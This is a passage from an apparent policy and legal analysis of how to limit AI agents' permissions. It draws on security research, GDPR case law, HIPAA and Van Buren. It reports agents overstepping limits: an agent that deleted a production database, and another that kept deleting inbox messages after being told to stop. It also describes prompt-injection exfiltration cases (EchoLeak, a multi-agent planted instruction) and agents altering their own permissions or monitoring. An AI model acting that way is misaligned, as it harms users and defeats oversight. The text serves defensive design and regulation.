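Checking actions one at a time also misses the problem. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may read a secret in one permitted step and send it out in another.

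### The lethal trifecta

The best-known dangerous combination has three parts. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Simon Willison is the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection". An attacker who wants to steal data through the email assistant needs all three:

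- With private data and untrusted content but no way out, the stranger's email can spoil the summary, but the stranger receives nothing.
- With untrusted content and a way out but no private data, the assistant may send spam, but it has no secrets to send.
- With private data and a way out but no untrusted content, the stranger's instructions never reach the model.

Suppose an agent can read private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can send data out, and that an attack on it succeeds with probability *q* in a year and costs the victim *v*. The yearly risk *R* of this theft is *qv* if the agent has all three permissions and 0 if any one is missing. If *A* is private data plus untrusted content and *B* is the ability to send data out, then *R*(*A*) + *R*(*B*) = 0, but *R*(*A* ∪ *B*) = *qv*.

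The zeros apply only to theft by prompt injection. An agent with private data and a way to send it out can still email the salary list to the wrong colleague by mistake. The zeros also hold only if the missing part is really missing, and it is hard to establish that an agent has no way to send data out. Willison calls the possible channels "almost limitless", and even a link that the user clicks can carry data.

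A single permission can also supply more than one of the three parts. Read access to a mailbox provides both private data and untrusted content, because anyone can email the user. One more permission can then supply the third part. Willison describes a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, that had all three parts by itself. It could read public comments, which anyone can write, open private code, and publish proposed changes. A rule limiting agents to one tool would still have allowed this combination.

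### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant that the company Aim Security discovered in 2025, combined the same three parts. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Copilot read email from outsiders, it had access to the organisation's own content, and its output could cause a request to an outside server. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known attacks on customers.

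Each part of the combination had an ordinary purpose. An AI assistant is of little use in an office if it can't read incoming mail or company documents. Data may also leave by a route that isn't on any list of tools, such as images that load automatically.

Microsoft gave the flaw a CVSS score of 9.3 (Critical) and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (High), another sign of how far competent assessors can differ.

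A related attack combined Gmail and web browsing in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. The request that leaked the data came from the service's own computers, so it might not have appeared in the logs of the user's employer. An inspector who relied on the deployer's records could miss such a leak.

### Meta's Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only stolen data, and a hijacked agent can also delete files or make payments. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the third part to deal with this. It says that within one session an agent should have at most two of these properties:

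- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as a record or a setting. An agent that needs all three properties should act only under supervision, for example by a person who approves its actions. The rule is modelled on a 2019 guideline for Chromium browser programmers. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, quotes the guideline as allowing at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

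Meta applies its rule to an email assistant in three ways. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A. It could work in a test environment without real data, which removes B. Or it could send messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, which limits C. Only the last version would let the assistant summarise all of a user's real mail, and it keeps most of what users want.

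Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule but objected to Meta's diagram because it labelled every pair "safe". He argued that an agent that reads untrusted content and can change things may do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter to its user. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

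Given this reply, the rule still holds, but it now depends heavily on what counts as "sensitive". An inspector deciding whether a shared calendar qualifies faces much the same problem as with "high-impact actions", which OWASP leaves undefined.

Applying the rule to each session separately creates a further difficulty if the agent has a memory. An agent might read a stranger's email on Monday, in a session with no power to act, and save a note about it. On Tuesday it might act on that note in a session that takes no input from strangers. Each session has two properties, but the stranger's instruction still reaches an agent that can act on it. The rule would need to count a saved note as untrustworthy input if its content came from a stranger.

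Meta also says that its Rule of Two supplements least privilege and doesn't cover agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges. A law about autonomy that relied on the rule would therefore have a serious gap. The Replit agent that deleted a production database could access sensitive systems (B) and change them (C), but no attacker was involved, so it could have satisfied the rule.

The case for restricting combinations is still strong because the main alternative, detecting malicious text, keeps failing. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Willison reports that the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

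### Older rules about combinations

Accountants have long restricted combinations of powers through separation of duty, which means that no single person can complete a sensitive transaction. For example, the clerk who adds a supplier to the books cannot also approve payments to suppliers. Fraud then requires two people, and a second person has a chance to catch honest mistakes. Saltzer and Schroeder included a similar principle among their eight design principles, using the example of a bank's safe-deposit box that opens only with two keys.

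For agents, the principle works only if the two parties can fail independently. If one agent adds suppliers and another pays them, but both use the same model and read the same fraudulent invoice, it may well fool both.

*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) makes permissions depend on what a person has already read. In its example, a consultant may advise any one bank, but after reading Bank A's files can no longer open those of its competitor, Bank B. Neither bank's files are forbidden at the start, so a list of forbidden files could not express the rule. The policy also restricts writing, because otherwise the consultant could copy Bank A's secrets into an oil company's file, where a colleague who advises Bank B might read them.

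Meta similarly allows an agent to start by searching the web without access to private data, then make a one-way switch in which it gains access to internal systems and loses the ability to communicate. The agent uses all three properties in one session, but it can't send anything out after it has seen private data.

Information-flow control is more precise because it follows the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that attaches two labels to each piece of data. A confidentiality label lists who may read it, and an integrity label records whether it came from a trusted source. When an agent combines data, the result keeps the restrictions of every source. If Ana and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both. Before each tool call, ordinary software compares the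 labels with a policy.

Under such a policy, the email assistant can keep both permissions. It may send a summary to the user's manager if the manager is allowed to read the underlying messages, but the software blocks the same summary if the recipient is a stranger.

### What restricting flows costs

Simple labelling makes an agent almost useless, because one email from a stranger marks everything the agent does afterwards as untrusted. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, avoid this with CaMeL, which splits the work:

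1. A planning model sees the user's request but no outside content, and writes a short program that carries out the task.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and returns values such as a summary or a date.
3. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a policy before each tool call.

The policy is needed because an attacker who can't add a step to the program may still be able to change a value it uses, such as an address.

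FIDES, a system from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, works similarly but lets the planning model receive small facts from untrusted text. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting that an email requests, the second model can output only "yes" or "no" to indicate whether the email requests one. An attacker can make that output wrong but can't put an instruction in it.

Two other designs keep private data away from the main model. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) gives the model a reference number and a short summary in place of an invoice. A separate trusted program inserts the real invoice after checking the whole request. Odersky and colleagues have the agent write its plan in a programming language whose compiler rejects any program that could send classified data out. In 120 tasks that included attacks, no secrets leaked and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 99.2% of the tasks,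 though the tasks were designed around the one kind of leak that the compiler prevents.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) limits which kinds of action an agent may combine, which makes it the closest of these designs to a list of forbidden combinations.

The table shows how many fewer tasks agents completed with each defence, mostly on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, travel and chat tasks.

| Defence | Tasks and model | Loss in tasks completed (percentage points) | Source |
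| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CaMeL, without data policies | Industrial maintenance, average of five models | 21.6 | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| CaMeL, without data policies | The same, average of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | 13.4 | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| FIDES, with policies | AgentDojo office tasks, GPT-4o | 16.0 | Costa and colleagues |
| FIDES, with policies | AgentDojo banking tasks, GPT-4o | 46.3 | Costa and colleagues |
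| SecureClaw | AgentDojo, GPT-4o mini | 9.3 | Ma and Schmid |
| Bounded Agents | AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.9 in strict mode, 8.6 in interactive mode | *Bounded Agents* |

The CaMeL figures, from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), understate CaMeL's full drawbacks because the tests used its split between models without any policy on data. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning the policies on halves the number of AgentDojo banking tasks that CaMeL completes.

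The banking tasks are affected most because they often depend on what the agent reads, as when it pays a bill whose details are in a file. Costa and colleagues classify 43.8% of the banking tasks this way, but only 5.0% of the office tasks.

In tests by Costa and colleagues, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies on. Another defence applies least privilege to each request. A model picks the tools that the request needs, and the agent may use only those. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), agents with this defence completed 83.7% of tasks, compared with 33.2% under the FIDES flow policy and 62.5% under a looser policy based on where data came from. But Costa and colleagues found that 20 attacks still succeeded when a model picked the tools, which can happen when the task and the attack need the same tools.

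Restricting flows will probably reduce performance less over time, since Peters-Gill and colleagues find that stronger models generally lose less, and companies have released better models since those tests. The checks can also miss some flows. Garby and colleagues show that CaMeL misses some information that a program reveals by leaving something unchanged. For example, if a program changes a setting only when an account balance is below a certain amount, an unchanged setting reveals that the balance is at least that amount.

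### Can an inspector find every dangerous combination?

An agent's 20 permissions can be combined into 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and a twenty-first adds 20 pairs and 190 triples. Nobody could review all of these combinations for every agent in a company.

Known combinations are much easier to check. For the trifecta, an inspector can check whether each permission supplies private data, untrusted content or a way to send data out. That takes three checks per permission, or 60 for 20 permissions. This method doesn't help with dangerous combinations that nobody has identified yet.

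An agent's permissions may also grow while it is running. Willison points out that the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to models, encourages users to mix tools from different sources. A user who adds a web-browsing tool to an assistant that already reads private mail may complete the trifecta without either tool's vendor knowing.

An agent can also use permissions held by other agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. They then asked the system to send a coworker a summary of the applicants. The agent that read the database and the agent that coordinated the work both kept to their plans. But the coordinator included the summary in its instructions to the third agent, which treated the planted text as an order and emailed the applicants' details to an outside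 address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that this gap exists in any such hierarchy of two or more agents if a tool returns untrusted content and agents can freely pass results to one another. Their remedy, sending instructions and data between agents separately, stopped every attack in their tests but reduced the share of tasks completed by a further 3.2 percentage points on average. If agents that can call each other lack this separation, an inspector should treat them as a single agent with all of their permissions.

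The hardest case is an agent that can change permissions, its own or another's. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied this problem in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), using a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file or other object. Each cell lists the rights that user or program has over the object. Commands check whether certain rights are present and, if so, add or remove rights, or create or delete rows and columns. They examined whether any series of commands could put a particular right into a cell that lacked it.

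They proved that no procedure can answer this question correctly for every such system. The proof shows that the commands can imitate any computer program, with the right appearing only if the program stops. Alan Turing had already shown that no general procedure can determine whether a program will stop.

The result does not make every system impossible to check. Some restricted kinds are decidable, meaning that a procedure always gives the right answer:

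- If each command makes only one change to the table, the question is decidable, though the answer may take a very long time to compute.
- If nobody can create new users or objects, there are finitely many possible tables. With five accounts, 20 resources and three kinds of right, the table has 300 yes-or-no entries and therefore 2^300 possible states, which is too many to search one by one.
- If rights spread only by a user "taking" them from, or "granting" them to, someone they are already connected to, a check takes time proportional to the size of the system. Lipton and Snyder (1977) proved this in *A Linear Time Algorithm for Deciding Subject Security*.

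An inspector can avoid checking all 2^300 states by treating every right as permanent. Rights can then only accumulate, so the table stops changing after at most 300 additions. This method may raise false alarms, but it finds every right that the agent could obtain through the listed commands.

The method needs a fixed list of accounts and resources. A deployer can provide that list for an agent that only handles mail, but not for one that creates new agents and gives them logins. A law could reasonably require deployers to use designs that somebody can check. The law would still need a separate check on data, because the mail theft happens without any change in permissions.

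### Listing combinations instead of tools

A rule that banned particular tools would have to ban email or web browsing, which are harmless in most agents. A rule could instead list combinations that an agent may not hold without a safeguard. The research supports at least these candidates:

| Combination | Harm | Possible safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private data, content from outsiders, and a way to send data out | Theft of data | Approved recipients only, or checks on data flows |
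| Content from outsiders and the power to change an important system | Sabotage or fraud | A person's approval of each change |
| Adding a payee and paying it | Fraudulent or mistaken payments | A person controls one of the two steps |
| Doing a job and changing the permissions or monitoring that limit it | Escape from every other limit | Someone else controls the limits |

Such a list doesn't depend on what the agent's job "needs", so a deployer couldn't get around it by describing the product more broadly. An inspector would still have to decide what counts as private or important and who counts as an outsider, but these questions are about the data and systems, which vary less than jobs do.

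An assistant that answers routine mail has every permission in the first combination, so a flat ban on that combination would outlaw it. The safeguards are therefore essential, but agents complete fewer tasks with them, and a regulator would need to decide which agents are dangerous enough to justify that loss.

A list of combinations would also miss harm that takes only one permission, such as a tidy-up agent deleting the only copy of some passwords. It would miss attacks that closely resemble the agent's assigned task, too. *Bounded Agents* counts 14 cases in which the attacker wanted the same kind of action as the user, such as a change to a scheduled payment. A list of combinations can't distinguish the attacker's action from the user's in these cases, so the agent would need limits on amounts and payees.

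The rule would have to apply to everything an agent can reach, including through its memory and other agents. Otherwise a deployer could comply by splitting one agent into two that communicate.

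## Legal tests of necessity and what they show about "excessive"

A list of dangerous combinations misses a single unneeded permission. A law meant to catch one would need a standard that depends on purpose, as OWASP's definition of "excessive" does. European courts regularly apply such a standard when they decide whether a company needs the personal data it uses, and they don't simply accept the company's own account of its purpose. US criminal law provides the main counterexample.

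### Purpose and necessity in the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. It covers "processing", which means almost anything a computer does with information about an identifiable person, so it applies to an email assistant that reads a company's mail. The organisation that decides why and how the processing happens is the "controller". Three of the controller's duties resemble the security principles for agents:

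- Purpose limitation, in Article 5, means collecting data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and not reusing it in ways that are incompatible with them.
- Data minimisation, also in Article 5, means using only data that is "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for those purposes.
- Data protection by design and by default, in Article 25, means building these limits into a system from the time the controller chooses it, and setting it to process only the necessary data by default.

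Data minimisation is similar to least privilege, but it limits data instead of permissions. Article 25 of the GDPR lets a regulator object to a badly configured assistant before it has leaked anything.

An engineer who follows OWASP can decide privately what a system is for, but a controller has to tell people the purpose when it collects their data. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the controller must also prove that its purposes are specified, explicit and legitimate. An inspector can therefore compare the system with a stated purpose, and the company has to justify any mismatch.

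The controller also needs a legal ground for the processing. Every ground except consent requires the processing to be "necessary" for something, such as performing a contract with the person or pursuing a legitimate interest.

### Facebook's data from elsewhere

The *Meta* case began when Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, found in 2019 that Meta was collecting data from outside Facebook about its users and merging it for personalised advertising without their consent, according to Fieldfisher's *The CJEU's judgement in Meta Platforms Inc v Bundekartellamt*. Meta appealed, and the German court asked the Court of Justice whether this processing could be necessary for Meta's contract with users.

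Under the Court's strict test, the processing must be "objectively indispensable" for a purpose integral to the contract. The controller must show that the main subject of the contract cannot be achieved without it, and there must be no workable, less intrusive alternative. It isn't enough for the processing to be useful or mentioned in the contract.

Meta's processing seemed to fail the necessity test. Personalised content is useful to Facebook's users, but Meta could offer them an equivalent social network without it. Data from Meta's other services was not necessary either, because people can use each service separately. The Court left the German court to verify both points.

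This partly answers the worry that a company would write the standard it is inspected against. Meta could describe Facebook as a personalised service in its terms, but the Court looked at what people had mainly signed up for. By the same reasoning, a deployer could not make a send function necessary just by listing it in the assistant's terms of use.

### Advertising without a time limit

Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, accepted Facebook's new terms in 2018. He then regularly received advertisements aimed at gay people and invitations to related events, according to SCL's *Court of Justice rules in another case brought by Max Schrems* (2024). He had also mentioned being gay at a public panel discussion.

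The EU Court of Justice ruled in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-446/21* (2024) that a social network cannot target advertising using all the personal data it obtains, without limits on time or type of data. Schrems's public remark about his sexual orientation did not entitle Meta to process other data about it from outside the platform. The case then went back to the Austrian Supreme Court for a final decision.

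Minimisation therefore limits the processing even when the purpose is as broad as "targeted advertising". But heise online's *ECJ* notes that the GDPR sets no specific period for storing data. Keeping everything forever is clearly too much, but a company that keeps it for two years can't tell from the ruling whether it complies, which is the usual drawback of a standard in Kaplow's sense.

### A title on a train ticket

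The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Arrêt de la Cour (première chambre)* (2025), the full judgment in the *Mousse* case, concerns the French rail company SNCF Connect, which required customers to tick "Monsieur" or "Madame" when buying a ticket online. Mousse, an association, complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, which rejected the complaint in 2021. It found that the title was necessary for the contract and that addressing customers by title followed accepted custom.

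The Court disagreed. Selling a ticket involves writing to the customer, and politeness may be part of that, but the company could use a greeting that doesn't depend on gender, as it apparently already did. A wrong title also seemed to have no effect on the journey, which suggested that the company could perform the contract without the customer's title. Engineers use a similar test when they remove permissions one at a time to see whether the job still works.

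SNCF Connect's second reason for collecting titles was that some night trains have carriages reserved for one gender and some disabled passengers need personal assistance. The Court accepted that the company might need the information from those passengers, but found that this did not justify collecting it from everyone, including people travelling by day. The Court also rejected the French government's argument that social customs should count when judging necessity.

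France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, then annulled the CNIL's decision. In *SNCF Connect must make the collection of titles optional and not mandatory*, the court reasons that an optional box would work just as well as a compulsory one for letting the company address people as they prefer.

The case is mixed evidence on whether competent assessors would agree about necessity. The CNIL, a specialist regulator, reached the opposite conclusion from the Court on a single box with two options. The Court ruled nearly four years after the CNIL's decision, and coding agents can have hundreds of releases in that time. But the ruling also applies to other companies, so a website that demands a title only to personalise its messages can now expect to lose. For that practice, the necessity standard has become almost a rule.

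### Minimum necessary in US health care

The US health privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) set a milder standard for "covered entities", such as hospitals and health insurers. As quoted in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, the rule requires them to make "reasonable efforts" to limit health information to the minimum necessary for the intended purpose. A hospital can therefore comply without proving that every item was indispensable.

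The exceptions are large. Ohio State University lists disclosures to health care providers for treatment, disclosures to the patient, uses the patient has authorised, uses that other laws require, and disclosures to the government for compliance investigations. The treatment exception probably reflects the danger of withholding too much, since a doctor who doesn't see an allergy record may prescribe the wrong drug. A rule for agents might need similar exceptions where too little access would be dangerous.

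HIPAA also makes the standard easier to apply. *Minimum Necessary*, guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services, says organisations should give access only to staff who need it for their roles. They can use standard protocols for routine requests and need to review only unusual ones individually. An organisation may not use or request a whole medical record unless it can specifically justify needing all of it.

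Regulators could copy this arrangement for agents by publishing standard sets of permissions for common jobs, such as bookkeeping, and requiring a written justification for any others. Most deployers would then follow something close to a rule, and only unusual agents would need an individual judgement.

HIPAA also lets a covered entity assume, when reasonable, that another covered entity is requesting only the minimum necessary information. This saves hospitals from duplicating work, but the same rule for AI agents would let an attacker who has hijacked one agent obtain data from another that accepts its requests without checking them.

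### The steps applied to an email assistant

With some simplification, a court that judges necessity works through these steps:

1. Fix the purpose.
2. Ask whether the means serves that purpose.
3. Ask whether a less intrusive means would reasonably do as well.

If the controller relies on a legitimate interest, the court also weighs that interest against the interests and rights of the people affected.

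Let *e*(*m*) be how well a means *m* achieves the purpose and *i*(*m*) how far it intrudes on people's rights. The means fails step 3 if there is an available alternative *m*′ for which

*e*(*m*′) ≥ *e*(*m*) and *i*(*m*′) < *i*(*m*)

Courts don't calculate either quantity, but the notation shows that an alternative has to be both less intrusive and about as effective.

The table applies the steps to two assistants. The answers are illustrative, and a court might reasonably differ on some of them.

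| Permission | Assistant that summarises new mail | Assistant that answers routine mail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read new messages | Necessary | Necessary |
| Read the whole archive | Fails step 3, since new messages and their threads are enough | Fails step 3 if earlier messages from the same sender are enough |
| Reply to the sender | Fails step 2 | Necessary, unless drafts would do as well |
| Send to any address | Fails step 2 | Fails step 3, since a right to reply is enough |
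| Read the calendar | Fails step 2 in most cases | Necessary only for messages about meetings |

The summariser's right to send is clearly unnecessary because it doesn't serve the purpose at all. Under the reasoning about night trains in *Mousse*, the fact that some messages ask for a meeting doesn't justify opening the calendar for every message. If a product offers both summaries and replies, the *Meta* judgment suggests assessing each service separately, so a customer who wants only summaries should not have to grant a right to send.

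It is harder to decide whether an assistant that only drafts replies would do as well as one that can send them. If the user has to check every reply, the assistant saves less time, so drafting is less effective and the permission to send passes step 3. The legal test counts user approval as an alternative only if the work gets done about as well with it. The test therefore avoids the difficulty with OWASP's principle of least agency, which leaves almost no autonomy if read literally.

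The drawback is that a small gain in convenience might be enough to make sending without approval "necessary". A court could still object when it weighs the competing interests, for example by finding that saving the user ten minutes a day doesn't justify the risk to everyone whose messages are in the mailbox. But different judges may well weigh those interests differently, so the result is harder to predict than that of step 2.

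A law about autonomy would also have to change what step 3 minimises. Under the GDPR, the less intrusive means is the one that interferes less with people's rights, especially privacy, and it isn't always the less autonomous one. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, suggests in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) that an agent could handle sensitive data without exposing it to human operators. For example, requiring a colleague to approve the assistant's replies reduces its autonomy but means one more person reads the user's private mail.

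The GDPR also leaves out harm that doesn't involve personal data. If an agent deletes a company's only copy of an engine design, its permission to delete the file may have been excessive, but data protection law provides little basis for judging that.

### Why the US Supreme Court rejected a test of purpose

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, searched a police database for a licence plate in exchange for money. He was allowed to use the database, but only for police work. Prosecutors charged him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which makes it a crime to exceed one's authorised access to a computer.

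In 2021 the Supreme Court decided by six votes to three that this was not a crime under the Act. As IPWatchdog (2021) reports, the majority held that people exceed their access when they obtain information from files, folders or databases that are off-limits to them, but not when they have an improper motive for obtaining information otherwise available to them. Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* quotes Justice Barrett's description of the test as "a gates-up-or-down inquiry". The information was available to Van Buren, so he did not exceed his access.

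A test based on purpose would have reached many people. ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* suggests that the case would interest anyone who has lied on a dating website or checked sports scores on a work computer. Employers and websites would in effect have decided what was criminal when they wrote their terms of use.

The government's reading would also have made a prison sentence depend on how an employer worded those terms. According to EFF, a digital rights group, the government argued that a ban on using a database for non-police purposes limited access, while a ban on using information from the database for those purposes did not. The Court rejected this distinction between two nearly identical wordings.

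Criminal law needs clearer limits partly because people can lose their liberty, so they should be able to tell in advance what is forbidden. A prosecutor would also have to prove why someone ran a search, whereas a controller under the GDPR has to declare its purpose beforehand. GDPR fines can be heavy, so companies need clarity too, but they can document their reasons, take advice and change a setting when a regulator objects. The *Mousse* litigation led to an optional tick box and a fresh review of the complaint.

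Even the line in *Van Buren* isn't perfectly clear, because the Court left open in a footnote whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies do too. EFF finds this odd, since most of the opinion seems to point towards technical barriers.

The test in *Van Buren* depends only on whether the permission existed. An excessive action uses a permission that somebody granted, so the test would never identify the action as excessive. The two tests could therefore work together. Regulators could use necessity to judge which permissions a deployer grants, and enforce it with orders and fines. Criminal penalties could be kept for clearer conduct, such as deliberately restoring a permission that a regulator has ordered the deployer to remove.

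### The assistant that is for everything

The main objection to a necessity test is that a general assistant has such a broad purpose that it seems to need everything. If the purpose is "help with office work", the assistant can plausibly use the mailbox, the calendar, the customer database and the company's bank account.

Data protection authorities have tried to deal with this at step 1. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) warns in *Data protection and privacy risks* that organisations could set an agent's purposes too broadly, to cover every potential operation. It requires a clear purpose at each stage of developing and using the agent, and says organisations should not give an agent information "just because it might be useful in the future". The ICO describes this way of managing an agent's access as equivalent to least privilege.

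The AEPD similarly states that using an AI agent "is not a purpose in itself". A company therefore has to answer step 1 by naming the activity, such as answering customers' complaints, rather than saying that it runs a general assistant. It also has to define which services and data the agent may use for that activity.

The AEPD then applies minimisation to each operation within the activity. When an agent replies to an email, the grammar check doesn't need the recipient's name, and the sending step needs the name but not an analysis of the text. In another example, an agent has to find out whether an employee is on an event's guest list. It could download the whole list, but asking the organiser about that one person would reveal less about everyone else.

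This approach makes "excessive" meaningful again by replacing one broad purpose with many narrow ones. The assistant may need the bank account to pay an invoice, but not to summarise a meeting. The approach works best if the software can grant and withdraw permissions for each task, as Google's researchers propose. If a single login gives the assistant access to everything all day, it can still use the bank account while summarising a meeting, however narrowly the deployer describes its tasks.

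The answer may also change as software improves, because Article 25 takes account of the state of the art and the cost. If a mail service offers only unrestricted sending, an assistant that answers mail has no workable alternative. If the service later adds a permission limited to replies, the unrestricted right becomes hard to justify. An inspector's finding could therefore become outdated even when the agent's tools and settings stay the same.

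The ICO reports that some of the people it consulted want users to choose in advance what an agent may see, while others prefer to give it more varied information because context improves its performance. Under the *Meta* judgment, this benefit is a weak argument for contractual necessity, since personalisation was useful to Facebook's users too. The argument is stronger under legitimate interests, because the Court accepts a wide range of interests as legitimate before it considers necessity.

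An agent can also go beyond a purpose that was clear at the start. The Turkish authority, the KVKK, lists this among its main concerns, according to Mondaq's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI*. Agents may use datasets that nobody foresaw, or reuse data from one task in another. The AEPD suggests separating an agent's memory by activity, so that what it learns while handling a person's complaint doesn't influence how it treats their job application.

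The EU's AI Act has its own concept of "intended purpose", which creates a different incentive. Article 3 defines it as the use the provider intends, as specified in the instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation. A provider that advertises an assistant as suitable for everything will find it harder to argue that the small print excludes a particular use. The intended purpose also helps determine whether a system counts as high-risk, which brings heavier duties. A system for sorting job applications generally counts as high-risk.

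A company benefits from describing its product broadly under OWASP's definition, but the AI Act gives it a reason to describe the product narrowly, because a broad description can bring the product into a high-risk category. If a law used the same description both to classify the product's risk and to limit its permissions, the company would have a reason to avoid describing it too broadly or too narrowly. The AI Act doesn't currently do this, because it does not limit an agent's permissions to what its intended purpose requires.

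Some agents would pass even a strict test of necessity and still be dangerous. An assistant that answers mail automatically may need to read strangers' messages, consult private information and send replies. The AEPD applies the Rule of Two to these three powers in a nearly identical case. It concludes that the configuration "should not be allowed", however useful the assistant is, and that if the assistant keeps the other two powers, a person should supervise any automatic action. The AEPD calls this a minimum threshold and still expects the controller to minimise the data and manage the remaining risks.

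## Human approval of high-impact actions as a legal requirement

The AEPD wants a person to supervise an email assistant that could otherwise be hijacked, and OWASP, Meta and Google also recommend human approval for an agent's most serious actions. A legislator who wants to require approval has to settle four things:

1. Which actions need it.
2. Who gives it.
3. What that person sees before deciding.
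4. What technically stops the action until then.

The rule "A person must approve high-impact actions" specifies almost none of this. A complete rule for the email assistant might require the mail server to hold every message to an outside address until the user has seen the address, text and attachments and pressed "send".

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and carried on when she told it to stop. Her instruction was only text that the model read, so nothing enforced it. IMDA recommends enforcing approval through the system instead where possible, and refusing the action by default if the approver can't be reached.

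The third part often fails in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval requests tend to show a command instead of its effects. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but whoever approves it authorises all the code in that file. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, adds a plain-language explanation, such as that a command will back up a database without changing it. This helps a reviewer acting in good faith, provided the agent describes the command accurately. If the agent writes the explanation, an attacker who has hijacked the agent may be able to control the explanation too.

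### Which actions have a high impact?

OWASP does not define "high-impact". The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre gives examples: deleting records, sending external emails, making purchases and changing permissions.

A law could replace the term with a more specific test. The table compares three.

| Test | Clear case | What it catches needlessly | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody can undo the action | Permanently deleting a file | A holiday auto-reply | Temporary access that lets someone copy secrets |
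| The action costs more than a set amount | A large payment | A routine rent payment | Deleting a database |
| The action affects third parties | A public post in the user's name | Accepting a meeting invitation | Deleting the user's only copy of a thesis |

Irreversibility is probably the best indicator of harm, but it can be hard to observe. For example, a deletion is permanent only if nobody kept a backup. IMDA adds that a change may be hard to reverse because of its consequences, such as creating a contract.

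A money limit sets the clearest threshold, but it needs to cover total spending as well as each payment, or an agent could split one large payment into many small ones. A test based on third-party effects is useful because users can accept risks to their own files but not to other people's.

Yan's work offers some evidence that assessors can agree on categories like these. Three people independently labelled 120 tools by type of action, data sensitivity, and whether the effects reached other people, money or the physical world. Their agreement was 0.88 or 0.89 on scales where 1 is perfect, even though Yan had deliberately included ambiguous tools. By comparison, agreement among CVSS users was as low as 0.02 on whether an attack needs another person to take part.

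However, the labels describe what a tool can do, not how much a particular use of it matters. "Sends messages" covers both a birthday greeting and a leaked contract. A list of action types is easier to apply than the term "high-impact", but it produces many requests to approve harmless actions.

### Dayos's three tiers

IMDA's framework includes a worked example from Dayos, a Singapore company that sells automation software. Dayos replaced its own IT help desk system with an agent that reads every internal request. Before switching it on, the company scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether somebody could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It used the scores to sort the ticket types into three tiers.

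| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the ticket once the employee who asked confirms |
| 2 | 30% | Corrections to how systems exchange data | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which a qualified engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Releases to live systems, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

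Of every 1,000 tickets, the agent would close 600 without an engineer, engineers would approve fixes for 300, and people would do the other 100 themselves. Dayos therefore uses approval for moderate risks. It keeps the agent away from the most serious actions, for which OWASP would rely on approval. This makes sense, because an engineer can approve a change to a security setting without reading it but has to understand the change to make it by hand.

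The tiers also show how hard it is to classify actions, even for a company that knows its own systems. Access requests are in tier 1 and permission changes are in tier 3, but granting access usually means changing someone's permissions. One assessor could easily put a ticket in tier 1 and another put the same ticket in tier 3.

Dayos counts tier 1 actions as fully reversible, and a reviewer audits a sample of them biweekly. But if an impostor asks for a password reset, the company can change the password again but can't recover any files the impostor has copied in the meantime. The employee's confirmation wouldn't help, because the impostor would be the one confirming. Dayos may well check identities separately, but a legal test of reversibility would still have to consider what an action makes possible as well as the action itself.

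### What the AI Act and the GDPR require

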